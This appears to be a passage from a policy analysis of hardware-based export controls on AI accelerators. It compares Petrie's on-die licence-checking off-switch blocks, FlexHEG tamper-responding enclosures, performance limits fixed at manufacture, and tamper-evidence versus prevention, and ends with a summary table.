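### Off-switches spread across the die

Petrie's 2025 design tries to remove the single point of failure by putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip. Each block controls a small but essential circuit, such as one that performs addition or routes data, and works as follows:

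1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

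The chip stops by default because officials cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing old licences. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one would be about one in 10^25.

Petrie puts each block at 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would equal 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an H100. Most of each block's transistors are in the circuit that checks signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates of about four transistors each, or about 36,000 transistors.

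Only about 4,000 transistors are left for the random-number generator, the allowance counter, the essential circuit and every defence, including the duplicate counters and circuits to detect interference that Petrie suggests. The blocks may therefore have to be larger than Petrie estimates. Even at four times the size, they would use only 2 per cent of the transistors, but manufacturers would notice the difference because they compete on how much computation they can fit on a die.

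In the main design, the blocks hold no secrets. The design requires that two things stay intact, the public key that verifies licences, which the manufacturer would wire permanently into the circuit, and the connection between each block and the circuit it controls. Both are in the die. Petrie treats everything outside a block as untrustworthy, including the part of the chip that collects the random numbers, so replacing components on the board would gain an attacker nothing directly. But the board still supplies the power, and the Xbox One attack showed that interfering with power can defeat a protection inside a die. Petrie answers that such interference is usually unreliable even against one circuit, and that if the blocks made their checks at random times, an attacker would have to succeed against thousands of them separately.

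The blocks also have to cover every route through the chip. If one route bypassed them, an owner might be able to rewrite software to use only that route. Petrie would therefore audit the layout to make sure every route passes through several blocks.

Petrie proposes mixing different block designs in each chip, including one that needs no random-number generator, one that uses a different kind of cryptography, and one that uses no cryptography. The third stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. About 100 licences over five years would expose up to half of the bits, and Petrie estimates that guessing a licence for one block would then take roughly a year. A drawback of this variety is that the last two designs rely on secrets stored in the chip.

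A hidden flaw in the off-switch or a stolen signing key could unlock chips in bulk. The off-switch could also stop chips that ought to work. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Licences that last for days would give owners time to restore a broken network connection. A power cut would cause more trouble, because it resets the allowance to zero and a data centre could not restart its chips until it had fresh licences.

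Petrie assumes the licensing authority would issue two licences per block per day. At that rate, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. That seems achievable with enough computers, but the service would have to be highly secure and almost always available.

The design has not been built. It would have to go into a new generation of chips, so it could not restrict accelerators already smuggled.

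### Sealed enclosures

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to put the control in a second processor beside the accelerator. Ansari says this "guarantee processor" would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. It could count computation, check licences or enforce rules that governments agree on later. Its designers recommend basing it on open-source security designs, which outsiders can examine for flaws.

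The enclosure's design draws on hardware security modules, the devices that banks and other organisations use to guard cryptographic keys. Laboratories test these modules against a US government standard, FIPS 140. Its highest level requires a protective layer around the whole module that detects penetration from any direction and makes the module erase its unencrypted secrets immediately. Petrie recommends storing the keys that sign licences in the same kind of certified module.

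A tamper-resistant enclosure is harder to build around an accelerator than around a device that only stores a cryptographic key. An H100 can draw 700 watts, all of which has to be removed as heat, and it needs fast connections to other chips. The enclosure therefore needs openings for pipes and cables, and each opening is a place to attack. Ansari notes that published work has not yet addressed how much performance an accelerator would lose if a second processor checked all its traffic.

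A FlexHEG enclosure has to protect the guarantee processor's keys, the sensors and the connection between the two processors. Much of this is on the board, where a workshop's tools can reach it, but the workshop has to avoid setting off the sensors. If someone defeated the guarantee processor and left the casing intact, the device could keep reporting normal operation.

The sensors could also go off when nobody is attacking, causing the enclosure to erase its keys and disable the accelerator. If this happened to one in a thousand accelerators each year, a company with 100,000 of them, worth $30,000 each, would lose the use of $3 million worth of hardware, unless the manufacturer could restore it.

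Ordinary repair is a bigger problem. If GPUs need repair every two to five years, a fleet of 10,000 would need 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year. Some would involve only a fan outside the enclosure, but replacing a part on the board would require opening the enclosure, which would set off the sensors just as an attack would.

Designers could shrink the enclosure so that the parts most likely to fail stay outside it, but then a workshop could tamper with those parts. Otherwise, approved repair centres would have to open the enclosure, check the contents, and install new keys. Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act already contains a version of this idea, since it lets a company vouch for its own chips only if it controls their repair and either does the work itself or directly supervises it. Approved repair centres would become targets for bribery and fraud, and owners would depend on the manufacturer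 for as long as they kept the chips.

Making accelerators useless once opened could help enforce export controls. Shops in Shenzhen keep smuggled accelerators running because Nvidia can't legally repair them. If the shops couldn't open the accelerators without ruining them, owners of smuggled chips would lose them when they failed, even if nobody ever located the chips. Lawful owners outside China would also lose the option of independent repair, which would matter most after Nvidia's usual three-year warranty ran out.

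Enclosures for data-centre accelerators are not yet mature products, although the modules that inspired FlexHEG are. Ansari lists FlexHEG among the computation-metering designs that still need research.

### Performance limits fixed at manufacture

A manufacturer can also sell a chip that never exceeds a threshold. The H800's reduced network bandwidth and the RTX 4090D's reduced performance are examples. Such a limit needs no licence, network connection, inspector or protected secret. It only has to be irreversible, which is easiest to achieve if the manufacturer permanently disables or omits circuits in the die. A limit that depends on firmware or on a component on the board would be easier to undo.

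If tampering defeated the speed limit, chips faster than their specification allows would appear on the market. Workshops have doubled the RTX 4090D's memory, but no public report describes a 4090D with its full speed restored. An inspector with access to a chip could detect restored speed with a speed test, which makes this one of the easier alterations to find.

The best-documented failure did not involve tampering. The A800 and H800 stayed within the 2022 thresholds but were still powerful enough to worry BIS, which tightened the rules a year later. Buyers may also compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. Ansari notes that export controls rely on governments being able to prevent this, although the controls give them no means of doing so.

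A fixed limit applies equally to everyone who buys the limited chip, but it doesn't restrict the full-speed version. It did not stop smugglers from taking unrestricted H100s to China. Companies have sold limited chips for years, so the technology is ready, but it can only complement controls that track the full-speed chips.

### Preventing tampering or revealing it

Designers can try to prevent an owner from tampering with a control, or to ensure that an inspector will detect it. Ansari argues for the second standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A preventive control has to withstand every attack invented during the chip's working life, but a control designed to reveal tampering can be defeated and still serve its purpose if the attacker can't hide the traces.

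Tamper evidence is an attractive standard for a treaty because each side could accept that the other's laboratories might be able to open a chip, and rely on finding out if they did. It is also less likely than an off-switch to shut down a data centre by mistake.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone sees it in time. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work in countries that have agreed to admit them, but American officials have no such access to a smuggler's customers in China. Even with annual inspections, an owner who altered chips at a random time between visits could use them for an average of six months before the next one. That could be long enough to train a large AI model. More frequent visits would shorten the delay, but inspectors who examine only a sample of chips would still miss some alterations.

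Location checks can provide some evidence of tampering from a distance. If an enclosure erases the signing key when someone opens it, the chip will fail its next location check wherever it is. Officials would still have to rule out an accident, as they would with any chip that stops responding. AI Frontiers argues that location verification is worth having even if nobody can make it fully secure, because an early warning lets BIS act faster and raises the smuggler's risk of getting caught.

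Preventive controls don't have to be perfect. An off-switch succeeds if defeating it costs more than the chip's owner would gain, even though a state laboratory could unlock a few chips. But a preventive control gives no warning when it fails. A reusable attack could unlock thousands of chips in a country without inspectors, and officials might first learn of it from a fall in black-market prices.

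The appropriate standard depends on where the chip is. Many smuggled chips first pass through a company that the exporter can identify, such as a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia. At that stage, evidence of tampering is enough, because officials can investigate the company, fine it or refuse it further exports. Once a chip reaches a buyer outside their jurisdiction, only a control that restricts its use has much effect.

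An authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence if the chip failed a location check, or if inspectors found that neighbouring chips had been altered. The chip would then stop working, even if no court could reach its owner, as long as the lock enforcing the licence held. Officials could also shut down a lawful customer's data centre by mistake, which helps to explain why Huizenga's text does not direct them to require an off-switch.

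### The controls compared

The maturity column describes versions built to withstand a hostile owner, where these differ from what companies already sell.

| Control | What must stay secret or intact | Where that is | What failure would look like | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with inspection | The link between each entry and a real chip | In records, and in the die if inspectors check electronic identities | Every entry matches, but the chips are elsewhere | Usable now where inspectors have access |
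| Location verification | The chip's signing key and the landmark servers | In the die and at the server sites | A false reply from the approved site, or silence that nobody investigates | Near deployment, but little tested against hostile owners |
| Licence enforced by firmware | The signature check, the usage record and the authority's private key | Mostly in the die, with firmware stored on the board | Chips run without a licence, perhaps after a software-only break | Basic checks could use existing security hardware, but secure metering needs research |
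| Off-switch spread across the die | The blocks, their public key and the authority's private key | In the die and with the authority | A shared flaw or stolen key unlocks chips in bulk, or lawful chips stop | Paper design for future chips |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | The second processor's keys, the sensors and the casing | Around and on the board | Normal reports from a compromised device, or lost keys after a fault or repair | Proven for small security modules, not for accelerators |
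| Performance limit fixed at manufacture | The disabled or missing circuits | In the die, if the manufacturer designs it well | Restored chips on sale, or lawful chips that are still too powerful | In commercial use |
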